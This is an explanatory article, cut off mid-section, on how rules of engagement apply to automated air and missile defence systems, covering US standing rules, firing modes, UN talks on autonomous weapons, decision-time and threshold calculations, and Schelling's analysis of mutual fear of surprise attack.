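# Rules of engagement for automated defence systems: how they are written and reviewed, and the pressure to fire first

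## What are rules of engagement, and which defence systems can fire automatically?

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Governments and commanders issue them to warships, air crews, missile batteries and infantry, both in wartime and on routine patrols. Some countries treat them as guidance and others as binding commands.

An automated defence system is a weapon that can detect, track and fire on incoming threats according to pre-set criteria, with or without a person approving each shot. A gun that fires seconds after its radar detects a missile leaves its crew no time to consider the rules of engagement, as a sentry could while a car approaches a gate. Officers therefore have to apply the rules beforehand, when they choose the gun's settings.

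### Law, tactics and force at home

The law of armed conflict is the body of treaties and custom that binds the parties to a war. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions to protect civilians. Rules of engagement must comply with that law and are usually more restrictive. For example, a government that fears drawing a neighbouring country into the war may forbid its pilots to fire across the border at an enemy aircraft, even if the law would allow it. But its rules cannot make it lawful to attack an ambulance that is carrying the wounded.

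The fullest public example of rules of engagement is the redacted copy of the US standing rules of June 2005 that the US Department of Defense (2023) released. Standing rules are permanent, but individual missions can add to or restrict them. These rules require US forces to follow the law of armed conflict in every armed conflict, however lawyers classify it, and to follow that law's principles and spirit in all other operations.

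Tactics are a separate matter: which missile to use, from what range, in what formation. The US standing rules leave nearly all of this to commanders, who may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a supplemental measure restricts it. (A supplemental measure is a numbered addition to the rules that grants or limits a specific use of force for a mission.)

At home, the United States has a separate set of rules for the use of force, which cover help to civil authorities, the defence of US territory on land, and guard duty at military bases. These rules reverse the default, so the Secretary of Defense must approve any weapon or tactic they do not already allow. The standing rules of engagement still govern air and sea defence of the homeland, even over US soil, unless the Secretary directs otherwise. A missile battery protecting an American city would therefore work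 under the same kind of rules as a battery abroad, while the sentries at its gate would follow the rules for the use of force.

### Two grounds for firing

Enclosure A of the US standing rules contains the core definitions. The Department of Defense left it unclassified so that American officers could use it when drawing up common rules with allies. The enclosure gives forces two grounds for firing.

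One is self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Both definitions also cover actual or threatened force that would impede the forces' mission. Enclosure A adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Personnel at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time.

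That sentence matters more when the target has not yet used force. A missile already flying at a ship is a hostile act, so the captain does not have to predict what the attacker will do. An aircraft that turns towards the ship, descends and ignores radio calls has not yet used force. If "imminent" meant "immediate", the captain might have to wait until the aircraft released a weapon. Under the American wording the captain may fire sooner, provided that the known facts support the judgement. But the definition contains no range, speed or number of seconds, and the enclosures on sea and air operations state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases. Anyone who wants software to act on hostile intent therefore has to turn an open-ended judgement into numbers.

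Forces acting in self-defence should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. They may keep firing only while the hostile acts or signs of hostile intent continue. Their response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires. A unit commander may also defend other US forces nearby, but defending foreign forces or foreign nationals is collective self-defence, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise. The commander of a US destroyer would need that authorisation before shooting down a missile aimed solely at an allied frigate.

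The other ground is mission authority against a declared hostile force, which is a military, paramilitary or civilian force, or a terrorist group, that the appropriate US authority has declared hostile. US forces can attack such a force once they have identified it, without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. A ship's crew could therefore fire on one of its bombers even as it flew away, whereas to fire in self-defence they would have to justify the attack by what the bomber was doing.

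Air defenders also work under a weapons control status, a commander's standing order that can change from hour to hour and differ between areas. Under *weapons hold* they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight* they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under *weapons free* at anything not identified as friendly. Suppose an aircraft sends no friendly code and answers no radio call, but it has threatened no one and nobody has positive evidence that it is an enemy. A crew may shoot it down under weapons free but must leave it alone under hold or tight.

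### One engagement, step by step

Militaries call the steps that lead to a shot the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. On a warship facing an unknown object low over the sea, it runs roughly like this:

1. Detect. A radar picks up an echo that stands out from waves, birds and weather.
2. Track. A computer links successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and course, and predicts where the object is going.
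3. Identify. The ship sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Crew and software also compare the track with airline routes, civil transponder signals and the flight profiles of known missiles.
4. Decide. A person, or a setting that a person chose earlier, matches the result to the grounds for firing and the weapons control status.
5. Fire. The computer calculates the aim point and the moment, and the ship launches a missile or opens up with a gun.
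6. Assess. The radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming, and the crew or the software fires again or stops.

Militaries began automating most of these steps long ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the functions to which the US military has added autonomy: acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to the target. Most of the difficulty is in steps three and four. Radar can measure an object's speed and course directly, but operators or software must infer whether it is an airliner, a friendly jet or an attacker. An aircraft that doesn't send a friendly reply may only have a broken transponder.

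The last step also has legal limits, because the US rules permit self-defence only while the hostile behaviour continues. A second burst therefore needs its own justification, which is obvious when a missile is still inbound but may not be when an aircraft has turned away.

### The main systems and their targets

How easily something harmless could be mistaken for a target depends largely on what a system is meant to shoot at. Ship guns have some of the most distinctive targets. The American Phalanx, a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own radar, was originally designed to destroy anti-ship missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, in the last mile or so before impact. Later versions can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones, which are easier to confuse with civilian traffic.

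Counter-rocket guns use much the same technology on land. In the mid-2000s the US military put Phalanx guns on trailers in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs fired at its bases. Nothing civilian flies like a mortar bomb, so the gun is unlikely to target a civilian aircraft by mistake. The main dangers are that stray rounds or debris will hit bystanders, or that a friendly aircraft will be in the line of fire. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, fires small guided missiles at short-range rockets and shells, and Israel has since used it against drones. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the battery need not fire at those headed for open ground.

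Aegis and Patriot cover far more sky. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, links a ship's radar to its missiles. Patriot is a land-based missile system that the US Army and many allies operate. Both can engage aircraft and cruise missiles, and suitably equipped Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can also hit ballistic missiles. Friendly jets and airliners use the same airspace as these targets, so misidentification can kill a crew or a planeload of passengers.

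Counter-drone systems are the most varied group. Some use guns, small missiles or interceptor drones, and others use lasers or radio jamming. Their targets are small, often slow, and can look like birds on radar. An armed drone may also be the same commercial model that a film crew flies.

The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a similar distinction in legal terms. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for United Nations arms talks, describes missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as military "by nature". An autonomous weapon that attacks such objects is much less likely to strike something civilian than one aimed at, for example, a bus that soldiers borrowed and have since returned. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the sensors have identified the target correctly.

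### From homing torpedoes to automatic mode

Weapons that find their own way to a target are more than eighty years old. In May 1943 the United States first used in combat the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that used hydrophones around its middle to follow the noise of German submarines. CNAS traces the automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the fear of atomic attack by bombers. From the late 1950s a computer network called SAGE combined radar reports from around the continental United States into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. The operators gave the order to engage, but SAGE could later send updates to the weapons without going through a person. The US Navy began a smaller version for its task forces in 1956.

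Fully automatic engagement came in the 1980s with systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which were designed to cope with air and missile raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. In the same period the United States was less willing to let weapons search for targets on the enemy's side. It fielded an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that could search for a ship by radar, but never used it in combat. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles, then search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. Pentagon leaders never fielded it, because they judged that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and duration of the search. CNAS, which favours continued development of such weapons, presents this as evidence of American restraint. The same concern helps explain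 why defences got automatic modes first, because a battery guards a known place against objects that come towards it.

Most of these defences can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires when its criteria are met unless a person stops it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), an article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated institute in Germany, describes air defences that can fire within seconds of detection in automatic mode. It names Phalanx as a system whose operator has only a limited time to intervene. According to the article, it is doubtful that anyone could hold the operator liable if those seconds were too few to check whether the threat was real.

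"Semi-automatic" is easily confused with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous", which describes weapons that attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

### Why states disagree about the word "autonomous"

Under the Pentagon's definition, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon. The 2023 wording, quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any weapon system that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action by an operator. It expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood note that it also covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and they consider it too broad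 for most purposes.

Britain, by contrast, defined autonomy very narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Ships' guns fall far short of that standard, so the government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, even though Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim. Britain replaced it with a less strict one in 2022, and still says it has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them.

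The widest argument has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. A group of government experts there spent three years on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems, and its delegates argued over single words. An earlier draft covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaign group's account of one session, describes adding the verb "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the week. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes it, referring to systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without a human operator's intervention. Each added verb gives a state another ground for arguing that a particular weapon is not covered.

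Delegates also disagreed about the words "with lethal force", which matter for interceptors because these mostly destroy machines. According to an automatic transcript of the 1 September 2026 session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel and Greece welcomed the phrase. Belgium and Denmark objected that it could exclude weapons that should be covered, and Canada and Norway preferred "force" alone. China was concerned about a proposal to exempt a weapon only if its users had fixed both the target and the moment of engagement. The Chinese delegate said that weapons triggered by a target's approach have existed since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance when they will fire. The proposal would therefore cover many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous.

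The wording that emerged, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood argue that this includes a gun that shoots down missiles, since debris from a destroyed missile can kill people on the ground. That fits the chair's explanation, in another machine transcript from the United Nations, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its primary function. The chair added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and not adopted them. The description covers a system that picks individual targets from a class people have defined, but not one for which people have chosen the specific target or group themselves. Norway's example of such a group was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular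 road.

On that reading, a Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode looks like an autonomous weapon, because it can kill an aircrew and chooses its targets from a class. Semi-automatic mode is harder to classify, because a person approves each target, which suggests it is not an autonomous weapon, but the same machine can still work without that approval. Türkiye put on record its view that the description does not prejudge later understandings, and that the text's provisions on human control do not rule out autonomous functions, "including for self-protection", within limits that a person has authorised.

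Whether a weapon is labelled automated or autonomous has few consequences in international law for now. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre notes that manual, automated and autonomous weapons must all meet the same legal rules. The text that the experts adopted on 5 September 2026 is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

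A treaty could affect existing defences, though even the stricter proposals could still allow them. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, which it expressly says include missiles. In November 2026 the CCW's member states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they left open whether it will be legally binding.

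## Why is there pressure to fire first?

A crew that waits before firing usually learns more about its target. An aircraft, for example, may answer the radio or turn away. But waiting is risky because time is short, the target may really be an attacker, and in a standoff the other side may fire out of fear that the crew is about to. These pressures need different remedies. A longer warning gives the crew more time and a better sensor reduces its doubt about the target, but neither will necessarily make the two sides in a standoff less afraid of each other.

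### The time budget

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it comes over the horizon, however powerful the ship's radar is. The range at which it can first appear depends on two heights:

range in km ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The formula comes from the geometry of a sphere, where the distance to the horizon from height h is roughly √(2Rh) and R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius one-third larger than the real one.

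In an illustrative case, a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile is approaching at a height of 5 metres. The missile comes into view about 27.6 km away. The ship must destroy it at least 5 km out, the radar and computer need 10 seconds to build a reliable track, and the interceptor flies for 6 seconds. The time left for the decision is the time the missile takes to cover the 22.6 km from first sight to the 5 km limit, minus those 16 seconds.

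| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km out | 75 s | 22.6 s |
| Tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for the decision | about 59 s | a little over 6 s |

In 59 seconds an officer can try the radio, look at the airline routes and ask the captain, but 6 seconds is barely enough to hear a report and answer it. Both figures are best cases, because waves and clutter can hide a small missile for a while after it crosses the horizon. If the radar picks up the faster missile 5 seconds late, the officer has less than 2 seconds.

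A higher radar or faster software can give the defender more time. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres extends the horizon by about 7.6 km, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile but under 8 against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km. If faster software cut the tracking time from 10 seconds to 4, the officer facing the faster missile would have almost twice as long to decide. Automating the early steps of an engagement can therefore leave more time for human judgement, provided that nobody uses the saved seconds for something else.

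The crew might use some of this time for a second shot. Suppose they want to see whether the first interceptor has hit before launching another, and allow 2 seconds to look and 6 for the second interceptor's flight. Against the slower missile, that leaves about 51 of the 59 seconds. Against the faster one, they don't have time to do this, so they must either launch two interceptors together or rely on one.

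Recent combat in the Red Sea shows how little time a crew can have to respond. From October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney spent months there shooting down missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Some were anti-ship ballistic missiles, which fly high enough for a ship to see them early but so fast that this helps little. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports the captain's estimate that such an engagement lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship's weapons could reach it, then make sure nobody was on deck.

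The captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that this took complete confidence in the watch teams, the systems and the tactical action officers, who direct the ship's weapons from its combat centre. He also credited "pre-planned responses", according to Stancy in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. These are his recollections at a homecoming press briefing, without timings from the ship's logs, but they are consistent with the time available, since a crew with nine seconds mostly carries out decisions that it or its commanders made earlier.

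The margin can also shrink unexpectedly. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of another destroyer, USS Gravely, before the ship's automated close-in gun shot it down. Officials quoted in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* said that destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more. At the illustrative speed of 300 metres a second, a missile takes more than 40 seconds to travel eight miles and about 5 seconds to travel one.

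The problem is worse when many missiles arrive together, because the officer has to check them all in the same short period. Suppose eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon at once and the officer needs 8 seconds to check and approve each target. The checks take 64 seconds and only 59 are available, so the officer can't finish the last one in time. With the faster missiles, there isn't time for even one check. The officer could instead approve the whole group with one decision, or switch the system to automatic mode.

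The Red Sea attacks were a limited test of that problem. On 26 December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles, but this took place over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Early in 2024 an analyst quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) said it remained to be seen how crews and systems would cope with more complex, coordinated salvos.

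A long campaign also gives crews a reason to hold back. A destroyer carries a limited number of interceptors, and a captain who fires at every doubtful track may run out before a real attack comes. Robertson said his crew began using the ship's five-inch gun against the more predictable targets so that they could keep fighting.

### Doubt about the target

Even with plenty of time, a crew can be unsure what it is looking at. It can then fire on something harmless, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner, or fail to fire on an attacker, as the crew of USS Stark did in 1987. The more a commander fears the second mistake compared with the first, the less evidence they will want before firing.

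A simple calculation makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, Lw the loss from a wrong shot and Lm the loss from a missed threat. Holding fire costs p × Lm on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × Lw. Firing is the less costly choice when

p > Lw/(Lw + Lm)

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a warship. If it is an airliner, shooting it down will kill 150 people. If it is an attacker and the crew does nothing, 50 sailors will die. If every life counts equally, firing minimises expected deaths only when the probability of an attack is above 150/(150 + 50), or 75 per cent. If the commander counted each sailor as worth three strangers, this threshold would fall to 50 per cent. A second layer of defence, such as a close-in gun, would let the crew wait for stronger evidence. If the gun had an even chance of stopping the attack later, the expected loss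 from not firing at an attacker now would fall to 25 lives, and the threshold would rise to about 86 per cent.

The threshold is much lower for small drones. If mistakenly shooting down a hobbyist's drone would cause an expected 0.1 deaths from falling debris, while missing an attack would kill ten people, the threshold is about 1 per cent. A weapons control status expresses a similar preference without numbers, with "weapons free" setting a low threshold and "weapons tight" a high one.

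Estimating p is harder, and a detector's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to it when attackers are rare. Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The crew therefore sees 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 9 per cent.

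A probability of nine per cent is well below the threshold for firing on the possible airliner, but above the threshold for the small drone. The alarm alone would justify firing on the aircraft only if the detector's false alarm rate fell from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,000. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the probability to about 91 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the detector's, which they often won't be. For example, a single electrical fault may cause an airliner to stray off its route and lose its transponder, making it look suspicious on both counts.

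The same detector's alarms are much more reliable in a heavy raid. If half the tracks are hostile, 99 per cent of its alarms are real. A setting that works well during a raid can therefore be dangerous the following week, when the attackers have gone and the airliners are back.

This calculation does not settle whether firing is lawful. It treats a sailor's death and a passenger's death as interchangeable losses, whereas under the law of armed conflict the first question is what the target is. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre quotes the treaty rule that parties must direct their operations "only against military objectives". In the example, a 2 per cent chance that the drone is hostile is enough to clear the threshold for firing, but the drone is still almost certainly a toy. Even if shooting it down by mistake would do little harm, that does not make it a military objective.

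Proportionality is also a different comparison, because a commander cannot measure the military advantage of an attack by counting lives. The formula takes p as given, but the duty to take precautions applies before the calculation. A crew with time for another radio call or a second sensor may be legally obliged to try it, and so to improve p before deciding.

The calculation is still useful for choosing and testing a system's settings, because no sensor is perfect and someone has to decide how many errors to tolerate. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre says only that a weapon's reviewers need to define that number. The nearest precedent it gives is the US Congress's limit of less than 1 per cent for failures in cluster munitions. As the rare-threat example shows, a 1 per cent rate of false alarms, though it sounds similar, could mean ten wrong alarms for each correct one.

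### Mutual fear

So far, whether the target is hostile has not depended on what the crew thinks of it. But when two armed opponents watch each other, what each intends may depend on what it expects the other to do. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

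Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

A simple model shows when that fear is enough to make a side fire first. Suppose a side loses *a* if it fires first, *b* if it is fired on first, and nothing if neither side fires.

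| | The other side holds | The other side fires |
|---|---|---|
| Fire first | a | a |
| Hold | 0 | b |

If the other side will fire with probability q, the expected loss from holding fire is q × b, while the loss from firing is *a* whether or not the other side fires. Firing therefore has the smaller expected loss when q exceeds *a*/b.

Suppose two rival warships are within missile range of each other during a crisis. A captain who fires first loses 20, from the return fire of whatever survives and the political damage of having started the fight. A captain who is fired on first loses 100. The threshold is therefore 20/100, or 0.2. A captain who sees a 10 per cent chance of attack faces an expected loss of 10 by waiting, and so waits. At 30 per cent the expected loss is 30, and firing looks better, even though both captains would prefer that nobody fired. The US rules have to restrain this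 temptation, and they wouldn't permit the shot on that basis alone.

It is closely related to the earlier threshold. In a footnote, Schelling compares the loss from wrongly attacking with the loss from wrongly failing to attack. The loss from a needless attack is *a*, and the loss from wrongly holding is b − a, because the captain would have lost *a* anyway. Substituting these losses for Lw and Lm in the formula gives a/b again.

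A defence that can absorb the first blow makes waiting safer. If it cuts *b* from 100 to 40, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Schelling gave the example of two gunfighters. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing early. A faster strike increases the pressure to fire first. If it destroys more of the other side's weapons before they can reply, and so cuts *a* from 20 to 10 while *b* stays at 100, the threshold falls to 0.1.

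Defences do not always reduce the pressure to fire first, however. A shield that protects a ship from a surprise attack may also protect it from retaliation after its own attack. If the shield cuts *b* to 40 and *a* to 8, the threshold is back at 0.2. The opponent may also conclude that the shielded ship is now more likely to fire, which gives the opponent more reason to fire first. A gun that can only hit missiles in their last mile gives little cause for this worry, but long-range missiles that can shoot down aircraft over the opponent's territory give more.

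The threshold falls further if a surprise attack brings a gain. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add such a gain for a side that attacks while its opponent holds back. In the example of the two ships, a gain of 10 would lower the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.11.

### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling tested whether a little fear on each side grows as each captain worries about the other's worries, and found that it doesn't always. He scored peace as 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack as 0.5, being surprised as −0.5 and a simultaneous attack as 0. Then he gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and let both sides know that chance.

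When the chance is 20 per cent on each side, restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both sides hold fire. Each can see that the other has too little reason to shoot, and the risk stays at 20 per cent. When the chance is 80 per cent on each side, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 per cent. Fear of the other side's fear adds no risk below that level but makes war certain above it.

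That result depends on both sides knowing the numbers. Baliga and Sjöström assume instead that each leader knows only their own cost of attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that this cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 120, that a surprise attack gains 10, and that being attacked causes a loss of 100. The 1 in 12 leaders whose cost is below 10 will attack whatever the other side does. Leaders with costs up to 17.5 will then attack for fear of meeting one of them. Fearing this larger group, leaders with costs up to about 23 will attack too, and the cutoff keeps rising until it settles at 40. A third of leaders then attack, most of them only out of fear.

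Reducing the loss from being attacked from 100 to 40 lowers the share to about 1 in 9. If instead that loss stayed at 100 but no leader would lose more than 90 by attacking, nobody would be peaceful enough to stop the spiral, and everyone would attack.

Talking can help, even though an aggressor would also claim to want peace. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the gain from surprise is small, exchanging messages that commit neither side to anything can make peace almost certain, even when everyone would otherwise attack. In their model, fairly tough leaders, who above all want to know what the opponent will do, send an aggressive message, and when both sides send one, both hold back. Two leaders who send peaceful messages can mostly trust each other, because true aggressors are rare. Mismatched messages lead to war. Two ships' crews with six seconds left are unlikely to read an exchange of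 threats as reassurance, so any such understanding would have to exist before the ships meet.

Schelling described another way for fear to grow, which is the most relevant to automated defences. He imagined a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, requiring less evidence of an attack reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A side that grows more worried will loosen its criteria for an alarm, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and loosens its own criteria too.

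The size of this effect depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent. If each reacts more than one for one, no level is stable. In Schelling's model, both sides could be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but neither wants to do so alone. The same problem can arise between friends, such as two armed watchmen patrolling a dark building, who would be safer if each were a little slower to shoot on sight.

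Such an agreement would be hard to check, because an opponent can count the launchers on a ship's deck but cannot easily see how much evidence its crew or software will require before firing. Schelling therefore suggested working on things both sides can observe. They could give up some of their ability to attack by surprise, or spend more on reliable warning systems, and the richer side might even find it worthwhile to pay for the other side's system.

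## How is the decision to fire divided between software and commanders?

Several people determine how much evidence a defence system needs before it fires, and most of them are nowhere near the launcher at the time. Governments and senior commanders approve the rules of engagement. An air defence commander sets the weapons control status, and the crew chooses a firing mode and its limits. Engineers wrote the software, often years earlier. The crew can also stop a shot if there is time. A shot should satisfy all of these controls, but some take seconds to change and others take months.

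### The layers of authority

The rules of engagement set the outer limits. A crew cannot widen them, and a commander who wants more latitude has to ask a higher headquarters, which can take hours or days. An air defence commander can change the weapons control status by radio within minutes. In US practice, a subordinate commander may tighten the status for their own units but not loosen it.

Headquarters also chooses how much of the decision to fire to leave to each battery. Under centralised control, a battery needs permission for every engagement except in self-defence. Under decentralised control, it may fire within its existing orders, and headquarters steps in only to stop it. Commanders therefore choose between approving each shot and keeping a veto, whether they are supervising people or machines.

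The captain of a ship, or the officer at a battery's console, picks the firing mode and the limits within which it applies, such as a sector of sky or a minimum speed. Changing the mode takes seconds, but working out new limits takes longer, so crews prepare several sets in advance. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for ships' manuals, requires manuals to describe what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic mode, and to include information that helps supervisors develop the ship's own doctrine.

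The software beneath these settings contains criteria that the crew cannot alter. Engineers decide how many radar echoes make a track, how the computer estimates speed and which flight profile counts as a ballistic missile. One US Navy self-defence system, for example, scores the quality of each track to limit how often it fires at something that isn't there. Changes to these criteria usually arrive in numbered software versions, which take time to test. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists three variants that the Navy tested aboard ships in the 2024 financial year. A crew that discovers a weakness in the code during a patrol can rarely repair it and has to work around it by tightening the settings.

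Commanders are therefore accountable for decisions that depend partly on other people's work. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to act on target recommendations from an AI system that the officer "neither built nor reviewed". According to the article, Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard for that officer to meet.

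The last layer is the means to stop firing. An operator can press a hold-fire switch in a second or two, but whether that helps depends on how far the engagement has gone and on the weapon, since gun rounds cannot be stopped once fired. US air defenders distinguish between "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue to the target, and "hold fire", an emergency order to stop firing and destroy any missiles in flight.

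Changing one of these layers does not automatically change the others. If headquarters tightens the status from free to tight, somebody has to enter the change or adjust the firing limits, and until then an automatic battery will keep firing under the old limits. A ship under weapons hold may still shoot down a missile aimed at it in self-defence, so its captain can leave a gun in automatic mode, provided that the gun's settings let it fire only at targets that amount to an attack.

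### Who does what in each mode

The firing mode determines how much of an engagement is left for the people at the console. Systems differ in detail, but a typical division looks like this:

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator searches the radar picture | Software | Software |
| Track | Operator starts the track and the computer helps to maintain it | Software | Software |
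| Identify | Operator, from friendly replies, radio calls and airline routes | Software proposes an identity and the operator checks it | Software applies pre-set criteria, which the operator can override if there is time |
| Decide | Operator or commander | Software recommends and a person approves | Software matches the target to the criteria and a person can veto |
| Fire | Operator launches, with computed aim | Software aims and launches after approval | Software |
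| Assess | Operator | Software reports and a person decides whether to fire again | Software checks and fires again unless a person stops it |

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, use a finer scale with five levels. At the first, a person finds and attacks a target unaided. At the second, a person chooses among targets that a program suggests. At the third, which corresponds to semi-automatic mode, the program chooses the target and a person must approve its choice. At the fourth, which corresponds to automatic mode, the program attacks unless a person supervising it vetoes the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks with no further human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default, allow the third and fourth only as internationally agreed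 exceptions, and rule out the fifth. They say the fourth might be acceptable for systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS gun, because these defend sites or vehicles with people in them.

Some military writers think such scales overlook earlier human decisions. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, as saying that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

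Decisions made in advance determine less when the target is unknown. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this objection to a Dutch position that locates human control in the planning of an attack. Planners can study a bridge for weeks, but not a target that nobody knew about beforehand. Most of an air defence battery's targets are unknown in this way, so its commander can plan for a type of target and an area of sky, but not for a particular aircraft.

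Even where the table gives a person a role, that person may have little to decide. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four of them in detail. They concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with few tasks, but very hard ones. In their view, operators have real control only if they understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation outside, and can question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too readily (automation bias). Bode and Watts want a treaty on human control, and they chose the four systems because each had brought down a civilian or friendly aircraft, so these cases cannot show how often supervision works. Their three conditions are still a fair test. An operator who has six seconds to approve a recommendation,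 and sees only the computer's label for the target, could fail all three in semi-automatic mode.

### Four systems in practice

**Aegis** leaves unusually many of the choices to the ship's crew. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a complete system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets and a computerised command and decision element at its core. A Naval Sea Systems Command history credits its automation with "almost instantaneous decisions to engage". Crews shape that automation with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules about a track's speed, height, range, direction and identity. An invented example is "if an air track gives no friendly reply, flies faster than 240 metres a second below 150 metres, and is within 35 kilometres and closing, then engage it".

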